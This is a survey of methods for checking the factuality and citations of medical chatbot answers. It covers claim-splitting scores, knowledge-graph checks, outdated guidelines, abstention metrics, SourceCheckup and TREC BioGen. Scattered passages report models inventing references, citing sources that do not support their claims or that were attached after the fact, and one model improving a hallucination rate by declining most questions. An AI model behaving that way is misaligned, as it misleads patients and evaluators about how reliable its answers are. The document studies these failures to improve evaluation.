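None of the fragments states the sentence's advice, so we can't tell from their labels whether the advice is sound. Filtering out everything that doesn't look like a plain fact is no better, because the filter may remove the whole sentence, and advice is usually what patients act on in a medical answer.

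MedScore, a measure from 2025, keeps the condition inside the claim, as in "People who take warfarin should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has prescribed it." Its developers first listed six faults a claim can have: it can be unverifiable, invented during splitting, incomplete, badly formed, dependent on missing context, or redundant. They then wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini, which receives each sentence with the surrounding text and turns it into claims that keep the necessary context. The evidence can be a language model's own knowledge, a particular document or a medical library, and the score is again the share of claims that the evidence supports.

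The MedScore test set contains 300 chatbot-style answers to patients' questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Each answer was a polished version of a real doctor's reply, so nearly all should have contained at least one claim to check.

| | FActScore | VeriScore | MedScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| Answers with no claims | 0% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Claims in the hand-checked sample | 75 | 10 | 39 |
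| Valid claims in that sample | 14 (19%) | 9 (90%) | 28 (72%) |

In a hand-checked sample of only three answers, MedScore found three times as many valid claims as VeriScore and twice as many as FActScore. Two annotators labelled the claims, with a kappa of 0.68. The counts over all 300 answers are firmer evidence that FActScore breaks sentences into too many pieces and that VeriScore skips much of what a patient would want checked.

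A larger comparison with human judgement used short, informal health answers in which people had already marked the passages that give information, causes or suggestions. VeriScore took 82% of its claims from these checkable passages, compared with 65% for MedScore and 60% for FActScore, but it extracted no claims from more than half of the answers. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily one penalises extracting nothing. When every answer that had checkable content but no extracted claims was given a score of −1, VeriScore fell to 47% and MedScore to 63%, while FActScore stayed at 60%.

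MedScore can still lose a qualification. One of the informal answers named starvation and laxatives as quick ways to lose weight but advised against them. VeriScore extracted no claims from it, and FActScore produced nine fragments, including one about the function of the word "however". MedScore produced three sensible-looking claims, but the one about laxatives recorded only that the answer mentioned them as a method and omitted the warning.

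Both comparisons test the splitting. They leave open whether MedScore's final scores match doctors' verdicts on which answers are true.

### The same answers at 32% and at 95%

MedScore's developers also scored the Reddit-based answers with each combination of splitter and evidence.

| Evidence | FActScore's claims | VeriScore's claims | MedScore's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 82% | 70% |
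| OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| The doctor's original reply | 81% | 94% | 93% |
| A medical library | 45% | 65% | 63% |

All the scores in the table are for the same answers, apart from those in which a splitter found nothing to check. OpenBioLLM, an open model trained further on medical text, accepted most of FActScore's malformed fragments, while GPT-4o rejected most of them. A high score from OpenBioLLM could therefore mean that the answer is good or that the model accepts claims too easily. VeriScore's percentages look good partly because it extracts so few claims and excludes the difficult ones from the calculation.

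Checking the answers against the doctor's reply also gives high scores, but here because the answers were rewrites of that reply. This check shows whether the rewriting added anything, just as checking a clinical note against the patient's record would show whether the note added anything. But it accepts any mistake the doctor made, as well as statements about the patient's story that no medical source could confirm.

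The medical library, which combined research abstracts, textbooks and a clinical reference work, gave much lower scores. The checker retrieved five passages per claim, and when none of them was relevant, it usually marked a true claim as false. Vague claims had the opposite advantage, because they fitted so many passages that something always seemed to back them. (The developers removed Wikipedia from the library after searches returned the plots of medical dramas.)

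A statement that a chatbot is "93% factual" therefore means little unless it names the splitter, the evidence and the judging model. MedScore recommends reporting several such scores instead of relying on one, and warns that the method can't detect omissions because it checks only what the answer says.

### How often the verdict on a claim is wrong

Amatya and colleagues found the same instability outside medicine. When they checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length. Two of the retrained models had scored below the original model and now scored above it. Changing the evidence source shifted scores far more than any training method had, and no training method improved substantially on the original model.

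Smaller choices also affected the results. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Answers without any claims normally count as zero precision, and leaving them out raised one model's average from 0.10 to 0.78.

Two of the researchers also checked individual verdicts by hand, independently labelling 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. They judged that 24 of these were not claims at all. Elsewhere, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and counted them as supported facts. The two researchers agreed with each other 78% of the time (kappa 0.50) on whether the evidence supported a claim, and VeriScore agreed with their shared verdicts 84% of the time (kappa 0.65).

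VeriScore was wrong more often when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. Where the two people agreed, 97% of the claims it had accepted were supported, but only 65% of those it had rejected were unsupported. The measured precision of the original model's biographies was 0.35. If those rates held for the biographies, the share of supported claims would be nearer 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57. This correction is rough because the sample mixed models and topics, but the increase of about 0.22 is larger than any difference between the long-form models in the study.

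This suggests that someone reviewing a medical answer should look up a rejected claim before concluding that it is false. The 97% is more encouraging, but the annotators saw the same kind of search results as the software and were told to ignore their own knowledge. The audit therefore tests whether VeriScore's verdicts follow from the search results, without checking that those results are correct.

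The relevance filter had a similar bias. Nearly all the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, which supports Song and colleagues' criticism of such filters. A filter prevents padding from raising an answer's score, but it also leaves useful claims unchecked.

### A knowledge graph as the evidence

When a text search fails, a checker can instead look claims up in a medical knowledge graph, a database of concepts such as drugs, diseases and symptoms, joined by named relations such as "is a symptom of". Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, using a checker called FAITH. GPT-4o first reduces an answer to three-part claims, for example (dry cough, is a symptom of, bronchiectasis). FAITH then finds each claim's two concepts in the Unified Medical Language System,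 a network of 3.4 million concepts from more than 200 medical vocabularies, and takes the shortest path between the two.

A claim's score is the similarity between its relation and the relations on the path, divided by a penalty for the path. The similarity is an average of cosine similarities between embeddings. The last step of the path has a penalty of 1/u, where u measures how closely that step's relation is associated with the claim's relation. Each earlier step has a penalty of e^(100 × PR)/u, where PR is the PageRank (a measure of centrality in the network) of the concept the step leads to. A path through a very general concept such as "disease" is therefore penalized more than one through a specific concept.

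Suppose the similarity is 0.9 and every u is 1. A direct link scores 0.9. A path through one obscure concept, with a PageRank near zero, scores 0.9/(1 + 1) = 0.45. A path through a hub with a PageRank of 0.005 scores 0.9/(1.65 + 1) = 0.34. The answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and a negative score is meant to indicate a contradiction.

Zhou and colleagues scored five models' answers to four sets of medical questions. FAITH separated all five models, whereas FActScore did not separate Llama 3.1 from GPT-4o-mini on one of the sets. Separating models is a weak test by itself, because a measure can do it by picking up length or style. More importantly, FAITH's scores correlated considerably better with clinicians' judgements than the other methods' scores did. FAITH also lets a reviewer see the path behind each score.

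However, the three-part form brings back the problem MedScore was built to solve. For example, advice that paracetamol is safe with warfarin up to a certain dose for a few days is reduced to a link between paracetamol and warfarin, without the dose or duration. Relation similarity may also miss some reversals, since "indication" and "contraindication" appear in similar contexts and could have similar embeddings.

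FAITH also leaves out any claim whose concepts it can't find in the graph. Zhou and colleagues regard this as the cautious choice, and it avoids penalizing true claims that the graph doesn't cover. But FAITH would also leave out a claim about a drug that the model invented, so the claim wouldn't lower the score. A text-based check would probably mark the same claim as unsupported. When FAITH is used as a safety check, the number of excluded claims should be reported alongside the score.

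### When the evidence is out of date

Libraries and knowledge graphs go out of date, most visibly when a new edition of a clinical guideline changes its advice. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a test built from 1,709 such changes, including withdrawn recommendations, new doses and thresholds, and broader or narrower patient eligibility. GPT-5 extracted the changes from pairs of guideline editions and checked them in a separate pass.

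In the main experiment, 14 models each received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and had to give the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged each response on whether it recognised the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included the whole revision. The table gives failure rates for four of the models, including the best (GPT-5.6 Sol) and the worst (Llama-3.1-8B).

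| Model | Did not recognise the change | Clinically incorrect | Did not fully include the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 8.4% | 22.1% |
| Phi-4 | 6.1% | 15.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2% | 19.8% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6% | 26.0% | 49.3% |

The model made these errors even when it had the new evidence. Typical errors were a missing qualifier, the wrong strength of recommendation or the wrong group of patients. Outright repetition of old advice was less common, occurring in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses. Telling that model to prioritize the new evidence lowered this to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete revisions.

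Two clinicians checked 300 responses and found that 52% included the full revision, compared with 57% in GPT-5's assessment. They judged 61 of the 144 responses with an incomplete revision clinically incorrect, but only one of the 156 with a complete revision. An incomplete revision is therefore a strong warning sign, though more than half of the responses with one were still clinically acceptable. Both clinicians were from surgical specialties and the sample deliberately included extra cases of some kinds of change, so the percentages don't apply to medicine in general.

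Suppose a claim check uses a library with only the old guideline. Two answers make ten claims each. They share eight true claims and differ in the other two, which concern a dose that the new edition changed.

| Answer | Score with the old library | Score with a current library |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the current dose | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Gives the old dose | 10/10 | 8/10 |

With the old library, the check scores the outdated answer higher, so training a model on this score would teach it to give outdated advice. A developer couldn't detect the problem from the score, because every label correctly records whether the library supports the claim. Adding the new guideline without removing the old one would help only partly, because retrieval could then return support for either dose, and both answers might get 10/10.

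Keeping the library current is necessary, but Zeng and colleagues' results suggest it isn't enough. The judge in a claim check is also a language model, and it must detect what a new recommendation changed and for which patients. ChronoEvo tested models on writing recommendations rather than labelling claims, which may be easier. Still, a judge that misses that a treatment is now recommended for fewer patients would accept a claim that recommends it for everybody. Testers could measure how often such errors occur by inserting superseded recommendations into otherwise good answers and counting how many the check accepts.

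### Wrong answers and abstentions

A model that doesn't know something can guess or say so. Claim checks handle the second response badly because "I'm not sure" contains nothing to verify and is dropped at the third step. Short-answer tests handle it better because each question asks for one fact and each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a test of this kind. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of abstaining:

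hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions).

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40 = 25%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The following month, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Leading models evidently differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining.

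The rate doesn't count correct answers, so a model can improve it by refusing more. Amatya and colleagues tested a published model, trained to abstain when unsure, on 500 questions from SimpleQA, another short-answer test. It declined 465 questions and answered two correctly, whereas the model it was built from declined 51 and answered nine correctly. By the formula above, the hallucination rate would have dropped from 90% to 7%. Accuracy on attempted questions only, the score that the model's developers used, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. Both figures improved even though the model gave fewer correct answers, so neither is informative without the number of correct answers.

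A low hallucination rate is a good sign in a model that will answer patients, but it doesn't replace grading the answers themselves. Each quiz question has one short reference answer, so the grader never has to decide whether a dose limit applies to this patient or whether two pieces of advice conflict. A long clinical answer can also express confidence on one point and appropriate uncertainty on the next, but each quiz response gets only one grade. Abstaining can also be unsafe. "I don't know" is the right quiz response when a model lacks the answer, but a chatbot that says only that to someone with crushing chest pain has failed to tell them to call an ambulance.

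## Checking the sources of medical answers: SourceCheckup

A claim check such as VeriScore looks for its own evidence and ignores any sources that the answer cites. A patient or doctor who wants to confirm the answer will usually start from those sources, which can fail in several ways. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI and health misinformation, separates the questions of whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A reader can also ask whether the link opens and whether the model used the source. For example, an answer might say that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people taking warfarin, and cite one article.

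| Question | How the citation could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Nobody ever published the article |
| Does the link open? | The page has moved or is behind a paywall |
| Does the text support the claim? | The article is about warfarin and diet |
| Is the source good evidence? | It is an anonymous forum post |
| Did the model use it? | The model answered from memory and added a link that seemed to fit |

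*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 157 studies of language model systems in health care that retrieve documents and answer from them. Only 41 of the studies tested whether answers were faithful to the evidence, and only 22 checked this in fine detail, such as claim by claim.

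### Invented and mismatched references

Early chatbots often made up references, so the first scores focused on bibliographic details. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts and gave each reference a Reference Hallucination Score. The score combines six bibliographic items, such as the title, with the reference's relevance to the prompt's keywords, and a higher score is worse. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing scored 11, Perplexity 7, and the research tools Elicit and SciSpace 1. Bard gave no references. The most common fault was a lack of relevance, which affected 308 of 500 references, while 169 had a fault in the title. Because relevance here means only a match with keywords, an article about warfarin and ibuprofen would count as relevant to a prompt about those drugs whatever it concluded.

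Later studies sort references into categories. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* calls a reference inaccurate if the publication exists but a detail is wrong, and hallucinated if reviewers can't find any such publication. A reader can correct a wrong year with a short search, but can't find an invented article.

A model can invent few or no citations and still give references that readers can't check. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of answers about a childhood urological operation, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40 citations, but 34 were general mentions of guidelines without enough detail to look up, and reviewers could fully verify only three. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 citations, while all 47 from OpenEvidence, a medical search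 tool, were verifiable.

Invented references have also appeared in published scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Audits that large have to be automated, and they make mistakes. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes an automated audit that searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an error if the article existed under a different identifier. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was flagged wrongly.

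A perfect bibliographic match does not show that the source contains the information it is cited for. *Prompt matters*, an earlier study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, recorded separately whether the source was real and whether it contained the information. A real source without the information would pass every check in the Reference Hallucination Score. Conversely, a link sometimes leads to a different page from the one named, but that page does contain the information.

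### The September 2026 report on wrong papers

*AI models fail at medical citations* (Yesil Science, 2026) summarises a medRxiv preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, which was the source of reports in September 2026 that leading models often cite the wrong medical papers. The researchers had three models with web search write 270 narrative reviews on cardiology, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rate of problems did not differ significantly between topics with many publications and topics with few.

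Only 0.6% of the errors were completely made-up references. In 77%, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article. Yesil Science describes this as citing real papers for claims those papers don't contain. But under the counting rule it reports, a reference with the right title and the wrong PubMed identifier would count as an error, while a correct reference to a paper that contradicts the text would not. The figures show that many reference lists are unreliable, but not how often the cited papers support the reviews' claims.

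The proposed remedy is Chain-of-Verification, a technique in which a model writes questions to test a draft, answers them separately and compares the answers with the draft. On 270 references that experts had already classified, it flagged 60 of the 62 faulty ones and passed 98.6% of the sound ones, wrongly flagging about three. In a thousand references with GPT-5.5's error rate, the same performance would catch about 111 of 115 faulty references and wrongly flag about 12 sound ones. An editor could use these results to decide which references to check first. The test covered only cardiology, and other fields may be harder.

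### From a question to a verdict

SourceCheckup automates the check for the third question in the table, whether the text of a source supports the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues built it in five steps (*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, 2024).

1. GPT-4 reads a web page and writes a medical question from it. The team used 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, the physicians' reference UpToDate and Reddit's r/AskDocs, which gave 1,200 questions. They wanted new questions because models may have memorised existing test sets.
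2. The model under test gives a short answer and a list of links.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements, as other claim checks do.
4. Software downloads every linked page and keeps those that return status code 200, the web's signal that a request succeeded.
5. GPT-4 reads each statement beside each page and decides whether the page contains the information needed to support it. Three statements and two pages make six verdicts. One favourable verdict is enough for a statement to count as supported.

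The last rule ignores where citations are placed. In the warfarin answer with three claims and two citations, the page cited for ibuprofen didn't mention bleeding. If the page cited for paracetamol did, SourceCheckup would count the ibuprofen claim as supported, although a reader who followed the ibuprofen citation would find no support for it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because some models put a footnote after each statement and others list all their links at the end of a paragraph, which makes it hard to tell which link was meant for which statement.

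The rule is also strict because GPT-4 checks one page at a time, so a statement supported only by two pages combined gets no credit. The usual citation recall would count it as supported.

### Three scores, and why the last is strictest

SourceCheckup reports three shares:

- valid links = links that return readable text ÷ links given;
- supported statements = statements that at least one page supports ÷ statements made;
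- fully supported responses = responses in which every statement has support ÷ all responses.

Within a single response, the third score can never be higher than the second, because one unsupported statement reduces the third score from 1 to 0. The same is true of averages over many responses if each response counts equally. The formula instead pools all the statements, so in rare cases the third score can be higher, when the unsupported statements are concentrated in a few very long responses. Link validity is a looser test because a link can open and still support none of the statements.

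The third score also falls as answers get longer. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a response with six statements is fully supported 53% of the time, and one with twelve 28% of the time. A model that writes more can therefore score worse without citing any less carefully. The third score is still the closest to a patient's position, since the patient doesn't know which statements are unsupported.

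### How the verdicts compare with physicians'

A physician checked the early steps. All 100 sampled questions fitted their source pages. GPT-4 had extracted 330 statements from 72 responses, and all of them appeared in those responses, but it had missed six others.

To check GPT-4's support verdicts, three physicians judged whether the source supported the statement in 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, and the physicians agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. GPT-4 agreed with individual physicians 81% to 88% of the time, averaging just under 85%, about as often as they agreed with one another. Each physician matched the majority 90% to 95% of the time, but that majority included the physician's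 own vote.

GPT-4 had written the statements in that sample, so the team also tested 100 pairs from Claude 2.1 and found 89% agreement. The 284 pairs came from the Mayo Clinic and Reddit questions, so the more technical UpToDate material went untested. Wu and colleagues report no kappa, so it is hard to say how much of the 88% agreement is due to chance.

Physicians also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 with web search had made and the judge had found unsupported by any source. They agreed with the judge on 105. So when SourceCheckup rejects a statement, the cited pages very probably don't support it.

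### Results from 2024 and 2025

| Model | Valid links | Supported statements | Fully supported responses | Valid links that support nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% | 44% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% | 65% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% | 65% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% | 68% |

The four models without web search had to recall links from memory, and many of the links didn't work. The Internet Archive held a copy of at most 6.5% of any model's dead links, so most were invented rather than pages that had since disappeared. With web search, almost all links worked, but nearly a third of statements were still unsupported.

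One reason is that GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in over 20% of its responses, even when the prompt asked for them. Among the responses that did include sources, at least 68% were fully supported, as were roughly 87% of the individual statements, assuming the unsourced responses were of typical length. A developer would want to know which problem is more common, because getting a model to always cite a source requires different work from getting it to cite the right one.

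Close to 80% of this model's responses to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with around 30% for the Reddit questions, which are more open-ended and often need several sources. The Mayo Clinic figure probably overstates the model's performance, since GPT-4 wrote each of those questions from a page that answers it.

The journal version, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, covers seven models. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support, and about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. These figures are almost the same as the preprint's.

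### Newer systems

All of these models are now obsolete. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined the same question in newer systems, but neither reran SourceCheckup, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with its results.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set a stricter task. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the relevant sections and had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation that supported it. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the section, ignoring small differences in formatting, and a model judge decided whether it supported the whole claim. The table shows the share of all claims that passed. For the last column, the judge could also look for missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the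 model had read.

| Model | Has an accurate quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Quotation or sections fully support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

Claude Opus 5 scores poorly in the third column and respectably in the fourth. Most of its claims had a basis in the guidelines, but the passages it quoted were too short to show it. A check of whole pages, as in SourceCheckup, would miss this weakness. A doctor with two minutes to check the answer would notice it, because the missing evidence could be anywhere in a long document. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases, and the judge's agreement with them (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.85).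 The questions were close to a best case, because the guidelines were known to contain the answers.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results. HallOumi, an open model trained to check statements against documents, found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. It was stricter than human coders in a sample of 100 statements, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

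The corrected figure still excludes 4,996 factual statements that have no citation, a fifth of all statements in the overviews. Counting them as failures, as in citation recall, would lower the supported share to about 40%. Overviews without any sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

### Objections to a support score

An unsupported statement may still be true. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they chose to measure support partly because medical experts can disagree about whether a claim is true. A reader who can open the source can at least judge it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a system could score perfectly by copying sentences from known sources, and they recommend using SourceCheckup alongside measures of quality.

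That reply is fair, but a single "unsupported" label covers both pages that don't mention a statement and pages that say the opposite, and their examples include one of each. *VerifAI* (2026), a biomedical search engine, uses the labels "support", "contradict" and "no evidence". Contradictions are what a patient most needs to hear about, but they are hard to detect. VerifAI's classifier mislabelled 6 of 27 contradictory examples, four of them as support, often because the statement and the source shared keywords.

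A paywalled page can return status code 200 but show only a login form, so the judge would find no support for a statement even if the full page supported it. This probably had little effect in SourceCheckup, because only 3% to 7% of valid links led to sites with paywalls, far too few to explain the gap between valid links and supported statements.

Agnoli and colleagues dealt with unreadable pages more carefully. They set aside 2,618 statements as indeterminate because no readable page supported them and at least one cited page wouldn't load. The uncorrected support rate of 47% would be 39% if none of these statements had support and 56% if all of them did. Setting them aside biases the rate slightly upwards, because a statement with one unreadable page still counts when another page supports it.

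SourceCheckup's verdict is yes or no, so partial support is harder to settle. Zhang and colleagues separate full from partial support and classify the ways a quotation can fall short of a claim. By far the most common is that the claim adds a detail missing from the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without giving the week. Other claims changed "should" to "must", extended advice for people with diabetes to everyone, or presented an association as a cause. Giving half a mark for partial support treats all of these alike, but recommending a drug to the wrong patients is much worse than adding a starting week that appears elsewhere in the guideline.

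Automatic checks can also be too strict. *Evidotes* (2026), a tool that adds research evidence to health posts, flagged 20 citations because their wording differed too much from the source, but a doctor found that 11 were valid paraphrases. The doctor also looked at 50 claims built from several quotations. A single source was enough for 43 of them. Five of the other seven combined information from more than one source, so SourceCheckup would probably reject them.

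### Support from a weak source

Support from an unreliable page is little evidence that an answer is true, but SourceCheckup doesn't score the quality of sources. It does list the sites that models cited most, such as the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. Other researchers grade sources, usually by visible signs of reliability. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined 615 sources cited by ChatGPT. About 65% named no author, 41% were undated or from before 2020, and 6% were journal articles. But a missing author doesn't make a page unreliable, because official health services often publish good advice without naming one.

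Agnoli and colleagues scored pages on six such signs, including whether the page gives its dates, references and conflicts of interest, and whether it comes from a qualified author or recognised institution. Pages cited by the AI Overviews scored lower than Google's top five ordinary results on four of the six, but the differences were small. The signs were also barely correlated with how well the answers met physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (−0.05 for one group of signs and 0.10 for the other).

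*SourceBench* (2026) uses a fine-tuned model to grade both the content and the metadata of 3,996 sources from 12 search systems. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) scores the credibility of sources separately from how well they support the answer. Multiplying the two scores would hide whether a system needs to choose better pages or write answers that follow them more faithfully.

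### Sources the model never used

A model can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a page that agrees, so a supporting citation may have had no part in producing the answer. Agnoli and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The share of supported statements in an overview was uncorrelated with its accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without sources scored about the same as those with them, 40.4% and 39.2% of the available points. However, an overview with sources had only about four statements to score, which makes its support rate very noisy and weakens the first result. The researchers also note that the sources themselves may be outdated, and that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

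Experiments inside models give more direct evidence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run to see what changes. The model's internal representation of the answer was not critical to the decision to cite, though it should have been if the citation depended on the answer. This suggests that a separate, parallel process can produce the citation.

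*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) also tests whether citations are faithful, but from outside the model, by planting words in a passage that doesn't answer the question. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a model answered Heath Ledger. After the researchers added four words to a passage about a cartoon, the model gave the same answer but switched its citation to that passage, although the article on Ledger was still available. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model in the test, cited unfaithfully on about one in seven questions from Wikipedia-based sets. Three versions trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better, so the paper proposes rewarding faithful citation directly.

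SourceCheckup only compares a model's statements with the pages it cites, so it can't detect whether a statement came from the page or from the model's memory. That may not matter to a reader who only wants to confirm a claim, since a page that supports the claim does so either way. It matters more to a hospital that adds a new guideline to its library and expects the answers to change. A model that answers from memory may keep recommending the old dose and cite the new guideline for it. The hospital could test for this by changing a dose in a copy of the guideline and checking whether the answer changes too.

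## Answers drawn from the research literature: TREC BioGen and ScholarQABench

SourceCheckup compares an answer with whatever pages the model cited, so two systems may have used quite different material. A comparison is fairer when every system gets the same questions and the same documents. TREC has run such a test, the Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) track, since 2024. Systems answer health questions using one collection of abstracts from PubMed, the US database of medical research, and clinicians grade the sentences and citations.

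### How BioGen grades an answer

*Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which had 65 questions. Forty came from members of the public who had written to the US National Library of Medicine, for example to ask how to treat sleep apnea naturally. The organisers based the other 25 on SourceCheckup's questions. Five teams entered 30 systems. Each could cite up to three abstracts per sentence from a collection of 20.7 million. Most searched for abstracts first and then had a language model write answers from them.

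Graders first decide whether the answer addresses the question at least partly. They then give each sentence one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Required | The answer would be incomplete without it |
| Borderline | Relevant, perhaps good to know, but not needed |
| Unnecessary | General background, for example, or advice to see a doctor when the patient already has |
| Inappropriate | Could harm the patient |

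Next they compare the sentence with each abstract it cites and give the abstract one of four labels. An abstract "supports" the sentence if at least one statement in it agrees and none disagrees. It "contradicts" the sentence if any statement in it disagrees. It is "neutral" if it is on the topic but neither confirms nor contradicts the sentence, and "not relevant" otherwise.

None of these labels shows whether a sentence is true. OHSU, the Oregon university that helps run the track, described the 2024 goal as correct citations for each sentence and for the answer as a whole. A false sentence could therefore get the two best labels, required and supported, if an outdated abstract supports it.

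The track's "precision" is the share of sentences that graders labelled "required", so it measures relevance rather than accuracy. Its "citation coverage" is the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation, which is close to citation recall, and its "citation support rate" is close to citation precision.

To measure recall, the organisers pool the required sentences from all the systems' answers to a question, and an algorithm sorts them by similarity of meaning into ten groups. An answer with sentences in four of the ten groups has a recall of 0.4. This saves experts from writing a list of required facts, but a fact that every system omitted can't form a group, so no system loses points for omitting it. There are also always ten groups, whether the question needs three facts or twenty.

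Even so, recall can reveal gaps in answers that are judged acceptable overall. On the 40 public questions, the system with the highest recall gave an acceptable answer every time, but its answers covered an average of only 43.5% of the groups.

### How far the clinicians agreed

The grades for those 40 questions are now a public dataset, MedAESQA, which Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025) describe in *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*. It contains 1,200 machine-written answers with 5,162 sentences and 8,111 citations. At least three clinicians graded each item, and the most common label became the final grade. The table shows the average share of graders who chose that label.

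| Sentence label | Agreement | Citation label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 72% | Supports | 82% |
| Borderline | 47% | Contradicts | 68% |
| Unnecessary | 48% | Neutral | 60% |
| Inappropriate | 51% | Not relevant | 100% |

When a sentence was officially labelled "inappropriate", only about half of the clinicians thought it could harm the patient. Such sentences are also rare. They make up 1.9% of the worst system's text, and 19 of the 30 systems have none. Differences between systems in harmful content therefore depend on a few sentences that the graders disagreed about.

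MedAESQA also includes an expert-written answer to each question, which gives another test of similarity to a reference text. The systems' average BERTScores ranged only from 0.834 to 0.858. The system with the highest average gave no citations, and the system with the best recall ranked 26th out of 30.

### Automatic labels against a blanket answer

BioACE is an attempt to replace the clinicians' labels with automatic ones. Gupta and colleagues tested its parts on MedAESQA's 40 questions, after using the other 25 BioGen questions for training and tuning. The last column below gives the F1, calculated from MedAESQA's counts, of a program that always gives the most common label.

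| Task | Best F1 | F1 of a blanket answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match an answer's facts to the experts' facts | 51 | – |
| Label sentences as required, borderline, unnecessary or inappropriate | 76 | 67 |
| Label citations as supporting or not | 79 | 81 |

Experts labelled 77% of the sentences as required. A program that labels every sentence as required gets an F1 of 87 out of 100 on that label and 0 on the others, which averages to 67 when each label is weighted by its frequency. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B with only a prompt, scores nine or ten points higher than this program. After further training on BioGen data, the same model scored 64, three points below the program.

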